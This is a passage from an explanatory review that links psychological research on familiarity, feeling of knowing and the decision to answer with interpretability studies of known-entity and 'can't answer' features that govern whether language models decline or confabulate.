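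Because faces and voices share the connection from the person node to the facts, a fault there should affect both equally. Hanley and colleagues therefore place most of these failures earlier, between the recognition units and the node. This differs from the fault they infer in ME. The network model allows for both faults, but it doesn't explain how a node could produce a very strong feeling of familiarity and still be too weakly active to retrieve an occupation. The stage model explains this more easily, because a voice unit can be strongly active while its connection to the node is weak.

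Students who had not fully identified a celebrity tried again. Half heard or saw the same extract, and the other half got both the face and the voice. The table gives the share of occupations they recalled on this second attempt in the first experiment.

| First attempt | Second attempt | After "familiar" only | After "unfamiliar" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | Voice again | 21% | 8% |
| Voice | Face and voice | 81% | 73% |
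| Face | Face again | 8% | 0% |
| Face | Face and voice | 31% | 7% |

When students saw the face, they recalled the occupation for 81% of the voices that had been only familiar. Students who saw the faces from the start recalled about 86% of all the celebrities' occupations, so failing to recall an occupation from the voice made little difference once the face was visible. In Tulving's terms, most of the missing facts were available in memory but not accessible from the voice.

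Adding a voice to a familiar-only face also raised recall, from 8% to 31%. This is more surprising, because voices are poor cues on their own. But the result comes from few cases, since students averaged only about three familiar-only faces each, or roughly 45 across the 15 students in each condition.

Hanley and colleagues take the benefit of a second cue as further evidence that the fault lies before the person node. They argue that a second route to the node would bypass a weak connection leading to it, but would not help if the block were between the node and the facts. This argument is less convincing than the one from the different rates for faces and voices, because in a network that adds up its inputs, a face and a voice together could also raise the node's activity enough to overcome a weak connection between the node and the facts.

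### Which cue helps depends on what is missing

Hanley and Cowell had already used cues to find where retrieval stops. They showed 60 students photographs of 48 celebrities and 48 unknown people. When a student couldn't name a celebrity, the researchers recorded whether the student found the face unfamiliar, found it only familiar, or also knew the person's occupation. Students who know the occupation but not the name often feel that the name is on the tip of their tongue.

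Each student then received one kind of cue. One group saw another photograph, and a second read a short biography. For the politician Michael Heseltine, the biography mentioned the nickname Tarzan and a dramatic resignation from the cabinet. The third group saw four sets of initials, one of them the celebrity's, with dashes for the missing letters. The proportions of names recalled were:

| Cue | Face unfamiliar | Face only familiar | Occupation known |
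|---|---|---|---|
| Another photograph | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Biography | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Initials | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.47 |

Biographies helped most when the face was only familiar, and initials helped most when the student already knew the occupation. This fits the stage model, in which people retrieve facts about a person before the name, so a biography should help with the first step and initials with the second.

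Because students may never have known some of the names, Hanley and Cowell repeated the analysis with only the names that students later picked out from four alternatives. Biographies still helped more with faces that were only familiar than with faces whose occupation students knew, and initials still showed the opposite pattern.

The biography result needs some caution, because a description of Heseltine can suggest his name to someone who hasn't recognized his photograph. Biographies elicited 41% of the names when the face had seemed unfamiliar and 52% when it had seemed familiar, a statistically reliable but modest difference.

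A new photograph helped about equally in all three states, although Hanley and Cowell had expected it to help most with unfamiliar faces, by activating the recognition unit. In a second experiment, a new photograph helped more than a repeat of the same one when the face had been unfamiliar or only familiar, but not when the student knew the occupation. Better visual input can therefore help with a face that is only familiar, as biographical facts can. This fits a weak connection to the person node better than processing that stops completely after the recognition unit.

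### Jon, KN and NB

ME had difficulty with facts about people. Patients with damage to the hippocampus can instead be unable to remember an encounter, as in the bus example, while keeping their general knowledge. The best-known is Jon, who became amnesic after a lack of oxygen around the time of birth. *Imagining fictitious and future experiences* describes him at 28, with hippocampi about half the normal volume and an IQ of 114. He attended a normal school and learned the facts he needed there, but he forgets television programs he has just seen and usually can't describe in detail what he did earlier in the day.

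Jon does much better on recognition tests than on recall tests. He answers "remember" for many of the items he recognizes, but his explanations of those answers contain little sign of recollection, according to *Subjective Experience of Episodic Memory and Metacognition*. He seems to answer "remember" when an item comes to mind easily and he feels confident. His brain potentials also lack the effect that researchers associate with recollection.

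KN, who lost about 45% of the volume of the hippocampal region on each side, shows a similar pattern. He recognized 48 of 50 words (75th percentile), but his recall of names was at the 1st percentile. Recall is usually harder than recognition, which could explain the gap, so KN also took two tests on which healthy people score about equally. He got 20 of 24 right on the recognition test and 7 of 24 on the recall test. His confidence ratings and brain potentials also indicated that he was relying on familiarity.

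If familiarity and recollection are separate processes, there should also be patients with impaired familiarity but intact recollection. *Familiarity impairments after anterior temporal-lobe resection with hippocampal sparing* (2020) describes this pattern in NB, whose surgery removed most of the left perirhinal cortex but spared the hippocampus. People who had the standard operation, which usually removes the hippocampus too, had impaired recollection and normal familiarity. Willment and Golby (2013), in *Hemispheric Lateralization Interrupted*, point out that NB and these patients had similar overall recognition scores. This counts against the single-process view that recollection is just stronger memory, because neither had clearly weaker memory overall.

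A later patient, MH, had damage to the perirhinal cortex and the same impairment as NB. But *Functional Specialization of the Medial Temporal Lobes in Human Recognition Memory*, which describes the case, also reports that patients with hippocampal damage had worse familiarity than healthy people. Across patients, the volume of the hippocampus predicted recollection. Familiarity depended on the volume of the neighboring parahippocampal cortex rather than the perirhinal cortex, where Bogacz and colleagues located their model. Slight damage to the parahippocampal cortex may therefore explain the impaired familiarity of both MH and the hippocampal patients. Yonelinas (2025), in *Unpacking the Medial Temporal Lobe*, still links familiarity to regions such as the perirhinal cortex and recollection to the hippocampus.

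Other patients do not fit the division. In *Fractionation of memory in medial temporal lobe amnesia*, the patients RH and JC had impaired familiarity wherever they had impaired recollection. *The amygdala is not necessary for the familiarity aspect of recognition memory* (2023) notes that few patients seem to have a selective deficit in familiarity like NB's.

One well-tested patient can refute a claim that two abilities always go together. ME shows that a person can be normal at judging whether names are familiar while being severely impaired at giving facts about the people named. But a single case can't establish how common a pattern is, or which region is responsible when the damage extends beyond the visible lesion. Jon's injury also dates from birth, so his brain may have developed differently from that of someone injured as an adult. Patients like NB and Jon together provide stronger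 evidence for separate processes than either does alone. Each does well on the task the other fails, so it is hard to argue that one task is just harder.

### Learning a name without learning about the person

Familiarity with names can also develop in people who have great difficulty learning new facts. H.M., whose severe amnesia followed surgery on both temporal lobes, did better than chance at picking out names that had become famous since his operation. *New semantic learning in patients with large medial temporal lobe lesions* (2008) tested two other patients on knowledge they could only have acquired after becoming amnesic. Both showed some learning, but a vague sense of familiarity with a word, face or object was enough to answer correctly. These tests don't require knowing why a name is famous, so doing well on them isn't evidence of biographical knowledge.

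The amnesic patient KC scored higher on unfamiliar names when the experimenters asked him to guess. A person may therefore have some information that they don't offer when they are free to say they don't know. But some of the improvement could be luck. To show that guessing has revealed knowledge, a test needs to compare the number of correct answers with the number expected by chance.

### Semantic dementia

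Evidence from larger groups of patients comes mainly from people with semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys general knowledge. It begins in the front parts of the temporal lobes and is often worse on one side at first. When the right side is worse, patients have particular trouble recognizing people by face or voice.

In *Differential aspects of familiar people recognition disorders*, Gainotti (2026) argues that much of this trouble begins before the search for facts. On this view, a face, voice or name automatically feels familiar when it matches a stored representation, and emotional significance contributes to the feeling. Gainotti reviews five studies of people with semantic dementia, tumors or other damage to the temporal lobes. In general, right-sided damage impaired familiarity for faces and voices, while left-sided damage impaired naming.

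Familiarity with names seems to depend more on the left side of the brain. In a study of 43 patients, those with left-sided damage were worse at judging whether names were familiar, and those with right-sided damage were worse with faces and voices. The two groups did not differ in how well they identified people. Another study, of 105 patients, linked right-sided damage to poor familiarity judgments and left-sided damage to difficulty retrieving facts and names. These results support a distinction between finding someone familiar and knowing facts about them, although Gainotti co-wrote two of the five studies under review.

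Gainotti's account places familiarity in the recognition units, as Bruce and Young did. The group results do not distinguish this account from the network model, which can also explain a loss limited to faces and voices. If damage weakened the connections from face and voice units to the person nodes, those nodes would still respond normally to names. ME's ability to match faces with names remains the more direct evidence for nodes that contain no facts.

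Sven Joubert and colleagues compared three patients who had the right-sided form with 20 healthy people. The patients were impaired at judging whether faces and voices were familiar, but not at judging names. They still could not give accurate facts about famous people from a face, a voice or a name. As in ME, normal familiarity with a name was not enough to produce a fact about the person. Gainotti accepts that these patients had lost knowledge as well as familiarity. Their responses to names are a closer parallel to a language model than most familiar-only responses to faces, because both the patient and the model start from a written or spoken name and need to supply a fact.

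## Experiments on feeling of knowing and the decision to answer

The patient ME could tell that a name was familiar but could say little about the person. Healthy people are briefly in a similar position when someone asks about a familiar name and no answer comes to mind. They can keep searching, guess, or say that they don't know. Their choice depends partly on the feeling of knowing, a prediction that they would recognize an answer they can't recall. Experiments since the 1960s suggest that people infer this feeling from indirect signs, including how familiar the question is. It can therefore mislead them, because it doesn't directly reflect what is in memory.

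### Recognizing an answer one could not recall

*Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience* (Hart, 1965) introduced the standard test, which researchers have since adapted for language models. People try to answer general-knowledge questions such as "Which planet is the largest in our solar system?" When they fail, they predict whether they would recognize the answer, and then choose from alternatives such as Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter. In two experiments, with 22 and 16 participants, Hart found that these predictions were relatively accurate. In Tulving's terms, people could partly tell an inaccessible answer from an unavailable one.

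Feeling-of-knowing judgments predict recognition with modest accuracy. In *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning*, Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) asked 32 students general-knowledge questions until each had missed 21. The students then compared the missed questions with one another and judged which answers they were most likely to recognize. On a four-alternative test of nine of these questions, they were right 49% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The average correlation (gamma) between feeling of knowing and recognition was 0.29.

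Gamma compares pairs of questions, one whose answer the person recognized and one whose answer they did not. If $C$ is the number of pairs in which the recognized answer had the stronger feeling of knowing, and $D$ is the number in which it had the weaker one, then

$$\gamma = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

A gamma of 0.29 means that the students' feeling of knowing ordered about 65% of pairs correctly, leaving out ties. Without ties, this percentage equals the AUROC, so the AUROC was roughly 0.65.

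Multiple-choice tests can make the feeling of knowing look less accurate than it is, because people sometimes guess correctly or eliminate wrong alternatives. Nelson and colleagues therefore tested nine other missed questions without alternatives. They flashed the correct answer on a screen for longer and longer until the student could read it. Students with a stronger feeling of knowing needed only slightly fewer flashes ($\gamma = -0.16$), so the flaws of multiple-choice tests are probably not the only reason for the feeling's modest accuracy.

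### Words on the tip of the tongue

People in a tip-of-the-tongue state can often report part of the word they are looking for. In *The “Tip of the Tongue” Phenomenon* (1966), Brown and McNeill read 56 students the definitions of 49 rare words, such as "sampan" and "nepotism". Students who couldn't produce a word but felt it was about to come guessed its first letter and number of syllables, and wrote down any other words that came to mind.

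Students reported 360 of these states. In 233 of them, the student later recalled the word or recognized it when the experimenter read it out, so Brown and McNeill could score the guesses. The students guessed the number of syllables correctly in 57% of cases. The paper also reports 57% for the first letter, but its detailed counts add up to 117 of 233, or 50%.

Both figures are well above what a general idea of the meaning would produce. For "sampan", a flat-bottomed boat, students wrote down words with a similar meaning, such as "barge" and "junk", and words with a similar sound, such as "Saipan" and "sarong". Words with a similar meaning had the right first letter only 8% of the time and the right number of syllables 20% of the time, compared with 49% and 48% for words with a similar sound.

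In 138 of the 233 cases, students recognized the word only when the experimenter read it out, and they may have simply accepted whatever they heard. In these cases, 42% of their first-letter guesses were correct. In another 36 cases, students recalled the intended word before hearing it, and 56% of the guesses were correct. In the other 59, they had been looking for a different word and recalled that one, and 66% were correct. People therefore had partial knowledge of the missing word, and it was more accurate when they were closer to recalling it.

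The experiment does not show how often the feeling is wrong. In the remaining 127 states, students neither accepted the word they heard nor recalled another, and some may have been searching for a word they didn't know. Cleary and Schwartz (2025), in *Introduction and History of Research on Tip-of-the-Tongue States*, define a tip-of-the-tongue state as a feeling that one can or will remember something. By this definition, a person can be in one even if the word is not in memory.

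People can also know more than they feel they know. Koriat and Lieblich (1974), in *What does a person in a "TOT" state know*, ran a modified version of the experiment with another 56 people and generally replicated its results. The accuracy of people's partial information about a word varied greatly between kinds of tip-of-the-tongue state, and they had some correct information even about words they said they didn't know at all.

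### Direct access or familiarity with the question

Hart proposed that people have a memory monitor, which detects whether an answer is in memory before they retrieve it. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compares this monitor to the directory on a computer disk, where a user can check whether a file exists without opening it. Such a monitor would save people from searching for things they never learned, and it would explain why the feeling of knowing is usually right. It could also explain why the feeling is less accurate in some people with frontal-lobe damage, a finding that Koriat (1998) reviews in *Metamemory*.

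Experimenters can strengthen the feeling of knowing without teaching people the answer. In *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, Reder and Ritter (1992) had people practice unfamiliar arithmetic problems and quickly decide whether they could retrieve each answer or needed to calculate it. Some later problems combined the numbers from a practiced problem with a different operation. People who had seen the numbers many times tended to think they could retrieve the answer, although they had never solved that problem. Reder and Ritter concluded that an early feeling of knowing comes from the familiarity of the parts of the question rather than from partly retrieving the answer. Psychologists call this cue familiarity.

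In *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, Schwartz and Metcalfe separated the effects of cue familiarity and access to the answer using pairs of words, in which the first word later served as the cue for the second. In two experiments, people either read the second word or generated it themselves. They had also rated half of the cue words for pleasantness in another task. Generating the second word improved recall but did not affect the feeling of knowing, while rating the cue strengthened the feeling of knowing but did not affect recall. If the feeling of knowing came from direct access to the answer, it should have been strengthened by generating the second word rather than by rating the cue.

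In 1993, Janet Metcalfe, Bennett Schwartz and Scott Joaquim further separated feeling of knowing from recall by giving some cues two different answers. A person might learn "table–rain" and later "table–coin". The competing answer made recall harder, but people's feeling of knowing was about as strong as when they had studied the same pair twice. The feeling rose with the number of times they had seen the cue.

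On the cue-familiarity account, someone who has often heard of the sprinter Pietro Mennea may have a strong feeling of knowing where he was born without ever having learned it. A known-entity feature in a language model resembles cue familiarity more than Hart's monitor, because it responds to the name rather than to the particular fact needed to answer the question.

### Accessibility

Koriat argues that the feeling depends on what comes to mind as people try to answer. They often think of fragments, such as a first letter, an association or a possible answer. The more information comes to mind, and the more easily, the stronger the feeling. Because people can't directly check whether the fragments are correct, wrong ones strengthen the feeling too.

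Earlier experiments could not test this last claim. In one from 1973, people studied three-letter strings and had to report three letters for each. The share of positive predictions rose from 32% when none of the letters was correct to 73% when two were. Because the number of letters reported was always the same, the experiment couldn't show whether the amount of information itself mattered.

Koriat let people leave gaps. Thirty students each saw 40 strings of four consonants, such as FKDR, for one second per string. After 18 seconds of naming colors, they reported as many of the letters as they could. They earned a point for each correct letter but nothing for a string if any letter was wrong, which gave them a reason to leave out letters they were unsure of. They then rated their chance of picking the string out of eight alternatives, from 0 to 100, and took the recognition test. The averages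 were:

| Letters reported, right or wrong | Feeling of knowing | Correct recognition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 12% |
| 1 | 21 | 53% |
| 2 | 40 | 51% |
| 3 | 64 | 70% |
| 4 | 88 | 90% |

The feeling of knowing rose with each additional letter. The top row is less certain than the others because only ten students ever reported no letters.

Koriat compared strings for which students had reported the same number of correct letters but different numbers of wrong ones. In 19 of 20 comparisons, the feeling of knowing was stronger when students had reported more wrong letters, but recognition was worse with more wrong letters in 15 of 19 comparisons. Twice, a student reported four wrong letters. Both students had written down the string from the previous trial, so they had retrieved a complete memory of the wrong string, yet their feeling of knowing averaged 90.

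The feeling of knowing was still a useful predictor overall, with an average gamma of 0.55. Koriat explains this by pointing out that 89% of the letters students reported were correct. Because memory mostly supplies correct information, the amount that comes to mind is usually a good sign that the answer is there, and people don't need a separate monitor to detect it.

If so, the feeling should mislead people when memory mostly supplies wrong information. Koriat had found this in 1976 by asking people to match English antonyms to antonyms in unfamiliar languages. Stronger feelings of knowing went with better accuracy on items most people got right, and with worse accuracy on items most people got wrong. Koriat (1995) extended the result to general-knowledge questions. For questions that tend to draw wrong answers, stronger feelings of knowing either didn't predict recognition or went with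 worse recognition. Someone who thinks of Sydney when asked for the capital of Australia may feel sure of knowing the answer, and may then choose Sydney on the recognition test.

In Koriat's experiment, students reported letters before rating their feeling of knowing, so reporting could have influenced the rating. In *The Relationship between Feelings-of-Knowing and Partial Knowledge for General Knowledge Questions*, Norman, Blakstad and colleagues (2016) had 26 people rate the feeling first. The feeling predicted recognition only when the partial knowledge people then reported was correct. This supports Koriat's explanation of why the feeling is usually accurate, although the sample was small. Norman and colleagues also note that earlier studies disagree about whether correct fragments strengthen the feeling more than wrong ones do.

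Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, propose that cue familiarity and accessibility both contribute to the feeling of knowing, but at different times. Familiarity with the question affects the feeling early. If familiarity is high enough, the person searches memory, and what they retrieve then affects the feeling too. An unfamiliar name would therefore produce a quick and lasting sense of not knowing, whereas a familiar name would start a search, and the information retrieved could strengthen the feeling whether or not it was correct. This would explain why Reder and Ritter, who required very fast judgments, found a strong effect of familiarity, while Koriat, who used meaningless strings and gave people time to search, found a strong effect of accessibility.

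### Deciding that one does not know

Sam Glucksberg and Michael McCloskey described a similar sequence in 1981 to explain how people decide that they don't know something. People first search memory for anything relevant to the question. If they find nothing, they say "don't know" at once. If they find something, they first check whether it answers the question, and say "don't know" only if it doesn't. For example, people can immediately say they don't know the birthplace of someone they have never heard of, but may go through several facts about a well-known politician before saying they don't know whether the politician plays the piano.

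To test this, Glucksberg and McCloskey taught people a set of statements, including explicit statements that certain facts were unknown. People later took longer to say "don't know" about those facts than about facts that had not been mentioned. If "don't know" were an answer like any other, studying it should have made people faster to give it. On the two-stage account, they are slower because the studied statement is relevant information that they have to examine.

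When a name is familiar, people often can't give a quick "don't know", because searching memory nearly always turns up something. They have to notice that none of it answers the question, and a familiar name could lead to a wrong answer if they don't. For example, someone who recalls that a sprinter competed for Italy might give Rome as the birthplace, because the fact is relevant and the city is plausible.

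The feeling of knowing may also affect how long people search. In the study by Nelson and colleagues, students had spent longer on questions they left blank when their feeling of knowing was stronger. For questions they answered wrongly, the relationship was absent or negative. The students reported the feeling only after the search, so the longer search might have caused the stronger feeling by bringing more fragments to mind. Koriat, Goldsmith and Halamish (2008), in *Controlled Processes in Voluntary Remembering*, treat the decision to start or skip a search as a separate step that comes before choosing a search strategy.

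### False fame and invented terms

In the false fame effect, people wrongly judge a name to be famous from its familiarity alone, without searching for a missing answer. *Becoming Famous Overnight* (Jacoby, Brown and colleagues, 1989) produced the effect by testing people a day after they read a list of names. *Becoming Famous Without Being Recognized* (Jacoby, Woloshyn and Kelley, 1989) produced it by dividing people's attention while they read the names. Both methods weaken recollection of the list, which would otherwise correct the mistake.

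A person who makes a familiarity error about a name may still have the information that would correct it in memory. In an experiment before the one with drawings of homes, Buchli (2019), in *False fame effects emerge following an internal context shift*, produced false fame by having people daydream between reading the names and judging them. The effect disappeared when Buchli reinstated the original mental context. In Tulving's terms, the memory of the list was still available after the daydream but inaccessible.

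Bjork and Bjork (2003) reasoned that names people had deliberately forgotten might influence their judgments more than names they had tried to remember, because forgetting removes the recollection but leaves the familiarity. They tested this with the false fame procedure and found that instructions to forget could make people more likely to mistake nonfamous names for famous ones.

How familiar a name must seem before people call it famous also varies. In experiments by Banaji and a colleague, participants pronounced 72 names of famous and non-famous men and women. One or two days later, they judged the fame of those names and 72 new ones. They called more of the men than the women famous. According to the analysis, they used a lower criterion for men, requiring less evidence of fame for a familiar male name than for a familiar female name. Two equally familiar names can therefore get different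 answers, because people also use their expectations about who is likely to be famous.

People's expectations about what they know can lead them to claim knowledge of things they have never encountered. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015), Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning asked people about concepts that didn't exist. People who rated their own financial knowledge highly were more likely to claim knowledge of invented financial terms, regardless of how much they actually knew. A general tendency to boast could explain both the high ratings and the false claims, but probably not entirely, because in a second study people who thought they knew a lot about one subject, such as biology, overclaimed specifically in that subject.

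An experiment supports a causal link between feeling knowledgeable about a subject and claiming to know things that don't exist. People who had just taken an easy geography quiz claimed to be familiar with more nonexistent places than people who had taken a hard one, according to the abstract reprinted by Bownds (2015), in *Overclaiming*. The easy quiz can't have taught them about nonexistent places, so it presumably made them feel knowledgeable about geography, and they inferred that they knew these places too. Nelson and colleagues had already listed expertise in a subject among the signs from which people may infer a feeling of knowing. Cue familiarity may also contribute, since invented terms are often new combinations of familiar words.

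### Monitoring and control

A person who thinks of an answer can still withhold it. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, divide this decision into two parts. Monitoring is judging how likely the answer is to be correct. Control is deciding whether to give it, by comparing that judgment with a threshold. A person may give a wrong answer because monitoring failed and they were too confident in it, or because control failed and they gave it despite realizing it was doubtful.

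In one of their experiments, which Koriat describes in *Metamemory*, students won one Israeli shekel for each correct answer to a general-knowledge question and lost one for each wrong answer. One group had to answer every question, and a second group could skip some. The second group was more accurate and earned more. Their confidence in an answer, measured in a separate phase, almost completely determined whether they gave it. The gamma correlation between confidence and answering was 0.93 when they chose from several options and 0.97 when they had to recall the answer.

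The best threshold depends on the payoffs. If a correct answer earns $G$, a wrong one costs $L$, and the answer has probability $p$ of being correct, giving it pays on average when

$$pG > (1-p)L, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

With one shekel at stake either way, the threshold is 0.5. If a wrong answer cost four shekels, it would be 0.8.

Suppose a student thinks of an answer to each of 100 questions. The student is 90% confident in 40 of the answers, 60% confident in 30 and 20% confident in the other 30, and these levels of confidence match the actual proportions correct. Raising the threshold has the following effects:

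| Minimum confidence | Answers given | Correct answers | Accuracy | Earnings if errors cost 1 | Earnings if errors cost 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 60 | 60% | 20 | −100 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 54 | 77% | 38 | −10 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 36 | 90% | 32 | 20 |

Raising the threshold for answering from 0.5 to 0.8 removes 12 wrong answers but also 18 correct ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful a wrong answer is.

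The size of the trade-off also depends on how well the student's confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. With perfect monitoring, the student could withhold all 40 wrong answers and still give all 60 correct ones. If the answers were 60% correct at every level of confidence, a student with a threshold of 0.8 would give 40 answers, 24 of them correct. The student would lose 36 correct answers and be no more accurate. Koriat and Goldsmith likewise found in experiments and simulations that both the gain in accuracy and the loss in quantity depended critically on the incentive to be accurate and on the quality of monitoring.

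Koriat and Goldsmith also tried questions for which confidence was a poor guide to correctness. Students relied on their confidence just as heavily, and would have lost a lot of money if the experimenters had made them pay. Koriat calls people "blind followers" of such judgments. The students did use their confidence properly to decide when to answer, giving the answers they believed and withholding those they doubted. A stricter confidence threshold for answering would not have helped much, because they felt sure about many of their wrong answers.

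Confidence also depends on factors unrelated to whether an answer is correct. In experiments by Ainat Pansky and Morris Goldsmith, described in the Psychonomic Society's *I know this guy. But wait, what was his name?*, people answered 30 multiple-choice questions, rated their confidence and decided which answers should count. Their confidence seemed to depend on how easily an answer came to mind compared with the answers to earlier questions. The same answer could therefore seem more certain after hard questions than after easy ones. Colleen Kelley and Stephen Lindsay showed people possible answers beforehand, in what seemed to be an unrelated task. People were then more confident when they gave those answers, including the wrong ones.

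## Interventions on features that mark a name as known

Psychologists can make a question seem more familiar, as Reder and Ritter did by having people practice with its numbers, but they can't directly raise or lower the sense of familiarity. In a language model, researchers can use steering to raise or lower the signal that marks a name as known. Experiments in several models show that this can affect whether the model declines to answer or invents an answer. It is harder to establish whether the signal causes the false statements that models make without steering.

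### Finding features for known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues searched for such features in the 2-billion-weight and 9-billion-weight versions (2B and 9B) of Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They took the names of basketball players, movies, cities and songs from the public database Wikidata and had the models complete sentences about each one's attributes. They called a name known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got every attribute wrong, and left out the rest.

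They then used sparse autoencoders to break down the vector at the last token of each name into features. For each feature, they computed the share of known names on which it was active, $f^{\text{known}}$, and the share of unknown names on which it was active, $f^{\text{unknown}}$. The difference is the feature's separation score:

$$s^{\text{known}} = f^{\text{known}} - f^{\text{unknown}}$$

Ferrando and colleagues scored every feature on each of the four entity types by subtracting the share of unknown names it is active on from the share of known names it is active on. A feature active on 90% of known players and 10% of unknown players would score 0.8 for players. Because that feature might still be useless for songs, they ranked features by their lowest score across the four types. The top feature is their known-entity feature. They reversed the subtraction to find an unknown-entity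 feature, which is active mainly on names the model can't answer questions about.

In Gemma 2 2B, the best scores rose through the early layers and leveled off around layer 9 of 26. The features that worked for all four types were also in the middle layers. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. The known-entity feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the unknown-entity feature responded to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown-entity features were active more often and the known-entity features less often.

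Ferrando and colleagues classed names as known or unknown by whether the model answered questions about them correctly, not by how often the names had appeared in training. This affects the comparison with human familiarity. If a model had processed a name thousands of times but got every attribute wrong, the name would count as unknown, and a feature that responded to it would get a lower separation score. The search therefore favors features that track whether the model is likely to recall facts about a name, which is closer to an accurate feeling of knowing than to a sense of having encountered the name before. But models usually recall more facts about names that appeared often in training, so the results can't show whether the feature tracks likely recall or past exposure.

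Lucky guesses also make the grouping slightly less accurate. If a model had a 10% chance of guessing each of four attributes correctly, it would get at least two right for about 5% of the names it had no information about.

### Steering Gemma 2 toward declining or answering

The sparse autoencoders came from the base version of Gemma 2, which only continues text. Google trained the chat version further, partly on examples of declining to answer. Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the base model's features affected when the chat model declined. They asked the chat model 100 questions about unknown names. They added a feature's direction to the model's vectors at the last token of the name and at the tokens that end the user's message. The added vector was about twice as long as the model's own vector at that layer.

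Without steering, Gemma 2 2B declined to answer some of the questions. Adding the unknown-entity feature made it decline almost 100% of them, for all four types of name. Adding the known-entity feature lowered the rate only slightly, although it could make the model confabulate in individual cases. For example, the unaltered model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist, but it invented an answer when the known-entity feature was added.

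Ferrando and colleagues also tried removing the unknown-entity direction from the model. If $d$ is that direction, written as a row of numbers with length 1, they changed every weight matrix $W$ that writes to the model's vectors:

$$W^{\text{new}} = W - W d^{\mathsf{T}} d$$

This subtracts from each row of $W$ the part that lies along $d$, so no layer can write in that direction. The model then declined far less often. Removal is better evidence than addition about what the model normally does, because adding a large vector can produce behavior that the direction never produces by itself. The drop also shows that the known-entity feature had a small effect even though there were abstentions it could have prevented. In Gemma 2 2B, there is much stronger evidence that a sign of unfamiliarity causes the model to decline than that a sign of familiarity causes it to answer.

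The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

### Effects on recall and on stated confidence

Steering with these features also affects the process that retrieves facts. Ferrando and colleagues found that the attention heads that retrieve attributes in Gemma 2 2B attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity feature at the end of a name reduced this attention, even when the name was known, while adding the known-entity feature increased it.

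The unknown-entity feature could therefore make the model abstain in two ways, by promoting the words of a refusal and by making facts about the person less accessible. The known-entity feature is roughly comparable to the familiarity of a question, which Koriat and Levy-Sadot proposed starts a search of memory in people. But stronger attention to Wilson Brown's name can't supply a fact the model never learned, and the attention heads may then pass on whatever weak associations the name has. This experiment measured attention rather than accuracy, so it doesn't show how many correct answers the model would lose or gain.

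The features had less influence when the model was asked about its own knowledge. Ferrando and colleagues asked whether it was sure it knew a given player, movie, city or song, and compared its scores for "Yes" and "No". It scored "Yes" higher even for unknown names. The known-entity feature slightly increased that preference, and the unknown-entity feature reduced the preference for "Yes" on known names.

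In a separate search, Ferrando and colleagues looked for signs of uncertainty about a particular question. They kept only the questions that a chat model had answered, rightly or wrongly, and examined its vectors just before the answer. They left out basketball players because the model declined nearly every question about them. In the original Gemma 2B, one feature tended to be more active before wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the same feature responds to statements that something is unknown or undisclosed, such as a report that the cause of a fire remains under investigation. The model had answered all of these questions, so a sign of uncertainty can be present without leading to an abstention. In Koriat and Goldsmith's terms, this would be a failure of control. But monitoring sometimes fails too, because in about a quarter of pairs of one wrong and one right answer,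 the feature is more active before the right one.

### The default "can't answer" circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They built a replacement model that uses 30 million features, many with a recognizable meaning, in place of the original's MLP neurons. For a single prompt, they could then draw an attribution graph showing which features contributed to the next token and to one another. Because the graph describes the replacement model rather than the original, they tested it by changing the same features in the original.

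Lindsey and colleagues' first example was Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to the model. When given the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" to continue, the model completed it with "pickleball". Lindsey and colleagues consider this reasonable for a system that predicts text, since the next word is very likely to be a sport. When a user asked the same thing in a chat, the model responded with an apology and a statement that it had no definitive record of such a sports figure. Training the model to act as an assistant had added something that blocked the guess.

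According to the attribution graph, this happens through a group of "can't answer" features. The chat format alone activates them, whatever the question. Features for unfamiliar names respond to the tokens of "Michael Batkin" and to first names in general, and they strengthen the "can't answer" features. Sports features push the model to name a sport, but the push toward an apology is stronger.

Lindsey and colleagues proposed that a model declines to answer by default unless features for known entities and known answers turn that default off. They tested this with a prompt about Michael Jordan. Features specific to Jordan activated the known-entity and known-answer features, which inhibited the "can't answer" features, and the model output "Basketball".

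The proposed mechanism amounts to a sum. If $b$ is the default activity from the chat format, $u$ the contribution from unfamiliar-name features and $k$ the inhibition from known-entity and known-answer features, the activity of the "can't answer" features is roughly

$$A = b + u - k$$

and the model declines when $A$ is high enough to outweigh the push toward an answer. Suppose that $b + u$ is 5 and that the model declines when $A$ is above 3. Batkin's name contributes no inhibition, so $A$ is 5 and the model declines. If Jordan's name contributes 5, $A$ is 0 and the model answers. A name that contributes 2.5 would also get an answer, even if the model had nothing correct to give. This sketch leaves out a good deal, including the fact that a known name would also lower $u$.

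The interventions mostly agreed with the proposal. When Lindsey and colleagues raised the known-entity and known-answer features on the Batkin question, the model named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. The added activity removed the obstacle to guessing but evidently contained no information about what Batkin played, which makes this the closest result so far to familiarity without recollection. When they lowered the known-answer features on the Jordan question, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

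Contrary to prediction, raising the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan question did not make the model decline. The pattern was nearly the opposite in Gemma 2, where the feature for unknown names had a strong effect and the feature for known names had little. The two studies used different models, features and prompts, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but the difference means that neither gives a general rule about which signal controls whether a model answers.

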